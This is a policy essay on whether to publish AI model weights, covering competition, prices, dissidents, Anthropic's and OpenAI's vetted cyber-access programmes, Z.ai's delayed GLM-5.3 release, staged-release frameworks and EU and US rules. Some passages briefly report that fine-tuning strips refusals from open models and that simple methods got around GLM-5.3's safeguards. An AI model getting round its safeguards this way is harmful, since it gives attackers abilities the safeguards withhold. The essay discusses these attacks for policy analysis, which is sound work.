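Dario Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement of 27 July. He accepted the first three arguments, though he qualified the claim that open weights strengthen competition with "at least for some use cases". He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would protect AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

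Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. It could do this without publishing its models. He wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China because he thinks China cannot overtake the United States without them. He also wants action against large-scale distillation, which partly gets around the chip controls. Finally, he wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

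Neither side wants a ban, and both would use targeted laws against unlawful distillation. They disagree about whether openness helps defenders and improves safeguards, and about what evidence should be enough to stop a release. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", though for a pandemic, proof of harm would come too late. Amodei wants the decision to be based on tests done before release.

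Both sides also worry about concentrated power, the signatories mostly in companies and Amodei mostly in states. The chip controls he supports would help keep the most advanced AI in American companies, including his own, so anyone who accepts the controls has to trust those companies or find another way to restrain them.

### Who would profit?

Each of the main companies has a commercial interest in this dispute. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when many firms train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips, as Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind. Microsoft rents out computers and sells software that uses AI, and cheaper models can make both more attractive. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists this motive among the reasons big companies support openness.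 Microsoft can also gain from closed models because it has invested billions in OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models. According to 杨 in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* ("Jensen Huang posts first, Musk shares"), both were preparing to go public at valuations close to $1 trillion, and free alternatives threaten those valuations. OpenAI has also published weights, and it eventually signed the letter. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, and it supports chip and distillation measures that would hold back its Chinese competitors. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but those claims may still be right.

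### Does publishing weights spread power?

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Published weights fit this description well, but the chips that run them do not, because a chip busy with one person's request can't process another's. For this reason, the 2025 paper *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that open models need publicly funded computing and institutions to run and maintain them.

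Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, and would treat the technology as a public good, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But in 2023 Seger led *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which concluded that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. It separated four kinds of power over AI and looked for other ways to share each of them:

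| Power over | What publishing weights does | Other ways to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Lets outsiders study and change the model | Training, technical support and access to computers |
| Use | Lets people adapt the model to their own needs | Let a few vetted users run a risky model and share the results, such as new medicines |
| Profits | Removes the developer's fee and adds competitors | Taxes, or pledges to give away extreme profits |
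| Governance | Very little | Citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen boards, regulation |

The last row matters most to the argument about concentration. Konwinski (2026) objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a company that controls access begins to see itself as the governor of a technology rather than its builder. The objection is fair, but a company that publishes weights also makes a decision for everyone else, and can't reverse it. Seger and colleagues concluded that the public should have a say in the choice to publish too.

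Most of the proposed alternatives to releasing weights are vulnerable because they depend on the company's consent or on a law. For example, a company can ignore the advice of a citizens' assembly. Once many people have copied a model's weights, the company can't take them back. Release therefore gives outsiders less power than the alternatives would, but that power is much more secure.

Download figures give a rough idea of how far that power has spread. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models by March 2026. About three-quarters were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which run on a laptop. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because automated software tests fetch small models repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

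Most of these people depend on very few developers. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the downloads, or 46%, and for 69% of the new models that people adapted from others' weights in February 2026. Alibaba can't withdraw the versions it has already released, but it can stop publishing new ones, and old models soon lose much of their value because the field moves so fast. According to a paper in *Nature*, excerpted by The Living Library, openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. The figures support this for the power to build new models, but they don't rule out gains for users.

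### Prices and the threat to leave

The clearest gain for users has been bargaining power. The start-up Lindy was spending more each month on Claude than on its 25 employees. In June 2026 it switched to DeepSeek's V4 and cut the cost of running its models by about 95%, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) ("Costs down 95%! Big US firms freeload on Chinese AI, and the truth behind it is sad"). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending.

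A company doesn't need its own chips to benefit in this way. If several hosts offer the same weights, the company can switch hosts when one raises its price and keep the model it built its product around. Licences that restrict large hosts, such as Kimi K3's, can weaken this protection. Lambert notes that the licence for Meta's Muse Spark Open also sets a revenue threshold.

The effect is visible in prices on OpenRouter, the marketplace for model access. The average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 at the end of November, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) ("OpenRouter's annual report"). OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models and another 33% to reuse of stored input.

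OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they aren't typical. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 people in charge of AI at American companies and found that open models received only 4% of their spending on models. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, but low prices also make the share of spending look smaller than the share of use. If open models cost a tenth as much per token, then 4% of the spending buys:

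4 / (4 + 96/10) ≈ 29% of the tokens

A discount of that size is realistic. 许's article *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* ("Cheap and capable: US firms increasingly like Chinese AI, whose share on OpenRouter reached 46%") quotes an OpenRouter analyst who says Chinese open models are priced 60% to 90% below the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models. It also reports that American developers kept raising the prices of their flagship models. Open weights evidently limit what anyone can charge for routine work much more than what they can charge for the best model.

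In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson worries about customers having no alternative to a handful of closed developers. He expects those developers would then charge much more, and says he would pay ten times today's prices without hesitation. He concedes that faster hardware might make good enough models easier to train, which would bring in new competitors.

Somebody still has to pay to train open models. Dean Ball of OpenAI has warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", with AI as a public good instead of a product. Bedor (2026), in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, replies that all commercial software, including frontier models, is built on open-source software. But Artzi points out that programmers can donate their own time to such projects, whereas training a model takes expensive hardware and electricity. If open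 developers also distill closed models, they depend partly on closed developers' spending, and cheap open models could eventually reduce the investment that makes them possible.

### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

One compromise is to release the weights of good models but keep the best ones closed. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Supporters argue that the risks of older abilities are better understood, and that the developer of a closed model can still restrict it if it turns out to be dangerous. Defenders also get time to prepare.

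AI Frontiers calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent their most important tools from a few companies. It also argues that rules on liability and licensing favour closed developers, who can comply more easily because they control their models after release. It would allow open release of frontier models by default. If necessary, governments could require outside tests and a documented decision before a release, which is close to what Amodei proposes.

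How much the delay matters depends on the work. Lindy did not need the best model. But at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for time horizons, agents using models four months behind can manage tasks less than half as long as agents using the newest models can (1/2^(4/3.6) ≈ 0.46). A business restricted to the older models could be at a serious disadvantage to its competitors in software or finance.

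The compromise is also weaker as a safety measure than it sounds, because open models will keep improving as closed ones do, and a fixed delay does not limit how dangerous they can become. If a closed model can help make a new biological weapon today, an open model that is six months behind will be able to do so in six months, unless someone has found a better safeguard or defence by then.

### Dissidents and the governments they oppose

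Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes a political case for open weights in the Journal of Democracy article *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He imagines a dissident who uses AI to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the provider can read her questions, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. An open-weight model running on her own laptop doesn't send her questions to anyone. Paying for a closed model also generally requires a credit card from a trusted bank, which billions of people lack. Gladstein has helped activists use AI assistants to build tools, including apps for the families of jailed dissidents.

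Open weights provide this privacy only when the user runs the model locally. A dissident who uses Kimi K3 through a hosting company has to trust that company just as she would have to trust OpenAI. Gladstein acknowledges that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants that activists need. Moonshot and Z.ai, which develop the strongest open models, publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, according to news.baeke.info (2026). A local model also offers no protection if the police seize the laptop or infect it with spyware.

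Governments can download the same weights and can afford far more hardware. Suppose a security service wants a model to read 1,000 tokens of private messages a day from each of a million people. Z.ai charges $0.15 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Fortune (2026). At that price:

1,000,000 people × 1,000 tokens = 1 billion tokens, or $150 a day

No provider could cut off a copy running in a government data centre.

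The danger added by open weights depends on what a government could get without them. China has its own AI companies, and Amodei expects the most dangerous model to be one that China trains in secret for its army and security ministry. Open weights matter more to a repressive government with no AI industry and no supplier willing to help. They can also help a government defend its people. Ukraine's acting digital minister writes in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that the country chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model.

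Gladstein's examples show that open models can help activists, but they don't show whether the models help activists more than the police. That probably depends heavily on the model's size. A small model gives a dissident a new capability but adds little for a state that can run a larger one. A model that needs a data-centre server mostly helps organisations that have such a server.

### Countries without a frontier developer

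Most countries have no company that can build a frontier model, so they depend on American or Chinese models. With a closed model, they also depend on the government of the developer's country. Axios reports that American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in 2026. No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model that a Canadian hospital already runs on its own computers.

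Mark Surman of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argues in Fortune (2026) that Canada, the European Union and other middle powers should build an open-source alternative together. The Tony Blair Institute also supports openness, but warns that open models alone do not make a country independent, because it still needs chips and cloud services, and its choice of model may draw it towards a particular supplier. For example, Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa. The institute advises most governments against training national models from scratch, because these soon fall behind. It recommends paying instead for the people, data and software needed to adapt whichever open model is best. Countries that can do this can change suppliers, which is a more realistic aim than doing without suppliers altogether.

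### If others will publish anyway

Chinese companies already supply most of the open language models that people use:

| Measure | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open language models up to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 56% |
| New models adapted from them, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 70% |
| Open-weight use in research papers built on one model family (Dunivin) | 60.5% |
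| Open-weight tokens on OpenRouter (凤凰网科技) | 83% |
| American companies' spending on open models (凤凰网科技) | 89% |

Broader counts of models on the Hugging Face platform give lower figures, though China leads in all of them. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of a year's downloads at 41%, while *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports 17.1% for China and 15.8% for the United States.

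In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) concludes that American restraint would only leave the field to China, whose models may have weaker safeguards. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Lambert and Brand's data suggest that people would use such models. Among large models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had fewer than expected.

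The argument is convincing for a model that is no more capable than those already available. If an American company had withheld a model equal to GLM-5.3 in September 2026, attackers could have downloaded GLM-5.3 instead. The argument is much less convincing for the strongest closed models, because no open model equals them. Keeping their weights private delays the spread of their capabilities until open models catch up. Publishing the weights would also give Chinese developers a better starting point than they could get through distillation.

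It also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing weights regardless of what Americans do. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) writes that they have done so until now because free weights and low prices attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. A company that already has the users may prefer to charge them. Moonshot has tightened its licence, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. If each country publishes because it expects the other to, a credible agreement could change what both do, even though restraint by one alone achieves little.

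Hedlin thinks such an agreement would be easier if both countries had strong open models, since each would then be giving up something comparable. Amodei accepts that his mandatory tests would have to apply in China too. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible, because preventing them is in China's interest as well.

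## What lies between a closed service and open weights?

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but a developer worried about misuse can delay it without keeping the model closed for good. The developer can give vetted users access first, hold the weights back for a while, publish a smaller or older model, or make publication depend on test results.

### The value of waiting

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them. A hosted model can go offline and come back. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5 returned for some US organisations after the export-control shutdown.

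Waiting is worth something if the developer may learn something important in the meantime. Suppose a company already sells access to a new model and is deciding whether to publish the weights now or in three months. The numbers are invented:

- There is a 10% chance that someone discovers a dangerous ability in the model within three months.
- If the weights are public by then, the discovery leads to 100 units of harm. If the model is still hosted, the company blocks the ability, cancels the release and prevents the harm.
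- Having the weights three months earlier is worth 6 units to the people who would use them.

Compared with waiting, publishing now is worth:

6 − 0.10 × 100 = −4 units

The company should therefore wait. If the chance of a discovery were below 6%, it should publish.

Now suppose a rival has already published an equally capable model. Attackers can use that one, so a second release might add only 5 units of harm instead of 100. If people still gain 6 units from having the second model early, publishing now is worth 6 − 0.10 × 5 = 5.5 units, and the company should publish. But users can also turn to the rival's model, which reduces what they lose by waiting. If the benefit falls to 0.3 units, publishing now is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and waiting is slightly better again. A rival's release therefore changes the answer only if it reduces the added harm by a larger proportion than the added benefit.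 It often will, because an attacker needs only one good model, while businesses gain from having a second supplier.

The calculation also assumes that the company would cancel the release after bad news. If it would publish anyway, waiting only gives other people time to prepare.

### Trusted access to a hosted model

Trusted access means giving a capable model only to users the provider has vetted. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model went to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million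 output tokens.

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results on 22 May in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in these projects as serious. People had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75.

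The last figure is low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and users then had to install the update. A head start therefore helps less if a few volunteers receive a large number of reports at the beginning.

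In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later.

In October Anthropic replaced this invitation-based arrangement with three levels of access that security workers can apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

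| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

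Glasswing's members move to the Specialized level. Individuals must show a government photo ID. Organisations at the upper two levels must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic generally records what approved users do so that it can look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at any time. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

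OpenAI planned for more users from the start. In April it intended to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). For approved users, OpenAI relaxes the filters that would otherwise block authorised defensive work. According to SecurityBrief UK, individuals who use the most permissive models must also turn on stronger account security, because a stolen login would give a criminal the same access its vetted owner has.

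In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme for defenders into two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work with general models, and Daybreak Red adds offensive tasks (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Days earlier the company had postponed its next model, Astra, because the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

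### Who gets left out?

Vetting favours organisations that can prove who they are. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can reach Anthropic's Red Team level only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates and can document recent work for a client. Independent researchers can't reach that level. Saxe complained in June that defenders were being denied Mythos just as attackers were getting open-weight agents that nobody could take away.

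Access to the findings was also in dispute. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Amodei in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk. Anthropic changed its disclosure rules amid this pressure, according to Quartz (2026).

The October rules address part of Saxe's complaint, because a volunteer who maintains open-source software can now apply for the Defense level and should hear back in two days. In August, Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund to give open-source developers free use of Claude (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)). People outside the programme benefit when a partner repairs software they use, as everyone who updated Firefox did. The objection is strongest for organisations that run their own unusual software, which no partner will check. Anthropic expected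 hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, but in June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

Vetting also gives a company power over the security of its customers and sometimes its competitors. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this work, but Anthropic still makes the decisions.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

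Z.ai combined trusted access with a delay. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said the weights would follow in about two weeks, after it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got the model first, in controlled settings, and wider access through the API came next. Z.ai announced the release of the weights on 28 August, though noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the upload to 25 August.

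Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, on much weaker evidence of danger.

Outsiders can't tell whether the two weeks of extra work found a problem or whether Z.ai fixed one. When it released the weights, Z.ai described the work only as a comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's report on GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains in detail how the company ran its capability benchmarks, down to the time limits and the websites the model could reach. It gives no results from the safety evaluation, names no partners and doesn't mention any change to the weights. Anthropic later found that simple methods got around the safeguards most of the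 time, which suggests that any improvement was small.

Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it can do this only on its own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's limits as temporary and those of OpenAI and Anthropic as permanent.

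The licence adds one lasting condition. A company with revenue above $10 billion a year must pass a security review, whose scope Z.ai decides, before it sells access to the model. This might improve safety at the largest cloud providers, but it is unlikely to affect attackers who run their own copies.

A short delay can still be worthwhile because little benefit is lost. In the invented example, waiting two weeks instead of three months would lose about 0.9 units of benefit (6 × 2/13). The wait is justified if two weeks of testing would uncover at least 9% of the dangers that would otherwise emerge within three months, since 0.09 × 10 = 0.9. Intensive tests by skilled partners might well uncover that many. But Z.ai announced the approximate release date before it had finished the tests, which makes it less likely that a bad result would have stopped the release.

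Two weeks is a very short head start for defenders. Z.ai offered to scan selected open-source projects for flaws, but at the pace Anthropic measured, a maintainer who received a report on the first day would have finished the patch about when the weights came out.

### Smaller and older models

While the full model's weights were on hold, Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence. Flash has 321 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion in the full model. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, according to noze. Flash had been out for longer, but many users evidently wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

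Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times as large as others, so one rule for all open weights would make little sense. But they called size a rough indicator of risk at best. GLM-5.3, for example, is the same size as GLM-5.2 but far better at building exploits, so a limit on parameters would have treated the two alike.

When a company has sold access to a model for a year, its staff have seen what people tried to do with it and which attempts succeeded. That is much more evidence than two weeks of testing can provide for a new model. But it covers only what people did through the hosted service, where nobody could alter the weights.

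### Making release depend on test results

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes tiered release. A developer would open a model further only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks, and would otherwise restrict or withhold the model. Outside evaluators and standard-setters would define the thresholds. When the paper was written, no common standard existed, so one company could publish a model that another considered too dangerous. A company could even ignore its own written safety policy without anyone noticing. The paper cites Meta, which published its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework.

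The main difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence of safety. Zhang quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A strict requirement to demonstrate safety would therefore block every powerful model, and a loose one would let a developer pass with very little testing.

Zhang proposes describing the attacker before the test begins, including their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer could then report that a model gave no significant help to, say, a skilled programmer with $10,000 and three months but no biology training. This is a much narrower claim than "safe", but other people can check it and see which attackers nobody has tested for. Fixing the description in advance also makes it harder to choose a weak attacker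 after seeing the results.

### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, published the most detailed procedure for open releases. It applies only to models whose dangerous abilities are close to the frontier. It leaves out loss of human control because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it more likely.

The work starts before training. The developer filters its data and estimates how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a difference that tends to grow with the size of the model. Once the model exists, the developer:

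1. attacks its own safeguards by fine-tuning, editing and merging the weights, to find out what a well-funded team could get the model to do
2. compares the result with existing tools and with closed models, to estimate the added risk
3. repeats the relevant tests after any material change to the data, training methods, tools or form of release
4. considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope
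5. places the model in one of three zones.

The first step matters even if most attackers have little skill, because one expert team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else. The fourth means the same model could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, for example if people have learned to install security updates faster.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
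|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies without safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, approve each downloader, or offer an API while evaluation continues |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for instance in cyber attack or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release |

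The developer should publish its technical report and test data with the weights. The documentation should also state whether the model reasons at length before answering, whether safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains.

This procedure is much more demanding than what most open developers have documented, and it rightly requires green-zone models to be acceptable without safeguards, since anyone can alter open weights. But Tse and colleagues leave the boundary between the zones to the developer's overall judgement, and accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, so a company that wants to publish can usually find a reason to. They also reserve the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Open models nearly always trail by some months, so few releases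 would ever get this scrutiny, however dangerous the models become.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, citing Z.ai's own announcement. Under their rules, a yellow-zone model should move to full publication only if the risk has fallen or new evidence shows that it was lower than the developer feared. They report no such evidence for GLM-5.3. They also report no results from a version with its safeguards removed, though such a version costs little to make.

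After publishing the weights, the developer can do much less. It can put hidden marks in the weights beforehand to help trace modified copies, though a determined person can remove them. It can watch its own hosted service for new kinds of misuse and assume that people are trying the same things with downloaded copies. Companies that host models can check who their customers are and watch for abuse. Platforms such as Hugging Face can do some of this too, but restrictions on the original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

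## What do governments allow and require?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get official permission before publishing a model's weights. China has made companies register exports of some AI technologies since October, and plans to require licences. All three governments can restrict future releases much more easily than weights that people have already downloaded.

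### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. A free download can count as providing a model. Under Article 53, a provider normally has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
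- publish a summary of the training data.

The first two duties don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, as long as the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. Providers of these models based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. Anyone can examine a published model, so some of the paperwork is less necessary. But it's hard to learn much about the training data from the weights, so providers must still produce the copyright policy and the summary.

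Many open-weight models don't qualify. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or restrict use above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence would very likely fail, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot. GLM-5.3's licence poses a similar problem, because it requires a security review for the largest companies. GLM-5.3-Flash qualifies because it has an MIT licence.

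### Where the exemption ends

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The 6 is there because, for each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For two older open-weight models, this gives:

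Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Llama's training used nearly four times as much computing power as the threshold and DeepSeek-V3's used a third of the threshold, yet V3 did at least as well on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. So computing power is only a rough measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens.

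A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users. The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public. Once anyone can download the weights, protecting them against theft has little use, but reducing the risks is harder because users can remove the safeguards.

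Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an open model can also become a provider if the modification uses more than about one third of the computing that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning, including the kind that removes refusals, uses far less.

### Can the Commission withdraw a downloaded model?

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

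A company ordered to withdraw a model it hosts can switch it off. If the model's weights are open, the company can delete its download page, and European hosting companies can stop offering the model. Modified versions may still circulate under other names, and neither step removes the copies on private computers, as Meta found after the LLaMA leak. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes the same point about released weights in *Towards European open digital ecosystems*.

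The European Commission's powers are most useful before a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer that expects to cross the EU AI Act's threshold has to notify the Commission during training, which may leave months for questions. But the Act doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer before uploading the weights. The threat of a fine may still make a company with European customers more careful, though it is a weaker deterrent for a developer with no European business.

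### From monitoring to intervention in the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, published a report on open-weight models. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Its chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that rival countries could learn from American open models, use them in military planning and weaken the effect of American chip controls. Two years later, the debate in Washington was mostly about Americans using Chinese models.

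In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted published weights, and so did not restrict most open development. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Its AI Action Plan, published in July, went further than the NTIA by encouraging open models, partly because they could become the standard for business and research worldwide. The plan let developers decide whether to publish weights.

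By 2026 the US government was also reviewing frontier models before release, but the scheme is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight models. If the aim is to catch dangers while someone can still act on them, open-weight models are the ones that most need this review. CAISI can test an open model without the developer's help, as it did with GLM-5.2, but only after the weights are public and anyone can download them.

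### The suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The government was worried about the models' hacking abilities, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), and had lifted the controls by 9 July.

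American export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. It was less clear whether letting someone send questions to a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave Anthropic's computers. The order also had a political drawback. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) lists decisions about model access made "on the fly" among the obstacles to the government's efforts to sell American AI abroad.

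Four days after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a less capable model that no government could have switched off in the same way.

### What can export controls still reach?

American export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain without restriction, which seems to include downloadable weights. Even if the government changed the rules, it could not retrieve copies people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The clearest chokepoints are steps before publication, such as buying advanced chips, renting computing power abroad and collecting a closed model's answers for distillation.

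Chip controls have had mixed results. An article in Lawfare calls them "a cautionary tale", because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. This is good evidence that the controls didn't stop Chinese progress, but the gap might have narrowed faster without them. The controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to release their models' weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that these companies lack the chips to serve many users while also training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the models on their own hardware.

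The government could also try to stop an American company from publishing weights, with an order like the one Anthropic received, but that would raise a First Amendment question. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption software, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. Weights are a harder case because programmers don't write them for each other to read, as they do source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. When American officials must approve speech in advance, as with film censorship in the 1960s, courts have required quick decisions and prompt judicial review. Similar deadlines for weights would leave officials little time for long safety tests.

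### What would a ban on Chinese models involve?

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, summarises the case for restricting Chinese models. By August, CAISI had published five reports on these models since January 2025. The reports found serious security flaws, weak safeguards and answers that followed Communist Party positions. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CNAS also accuses Chinese developers of using smuggled chips and distilling American models, and argues that their free models are displacing American developers of open models.

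Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed American developers and leave leadership in open models to other countries. A ban on only Chinese models would avoid some of these effects and might help American open developers, but their customers would have fewer models to choose from.

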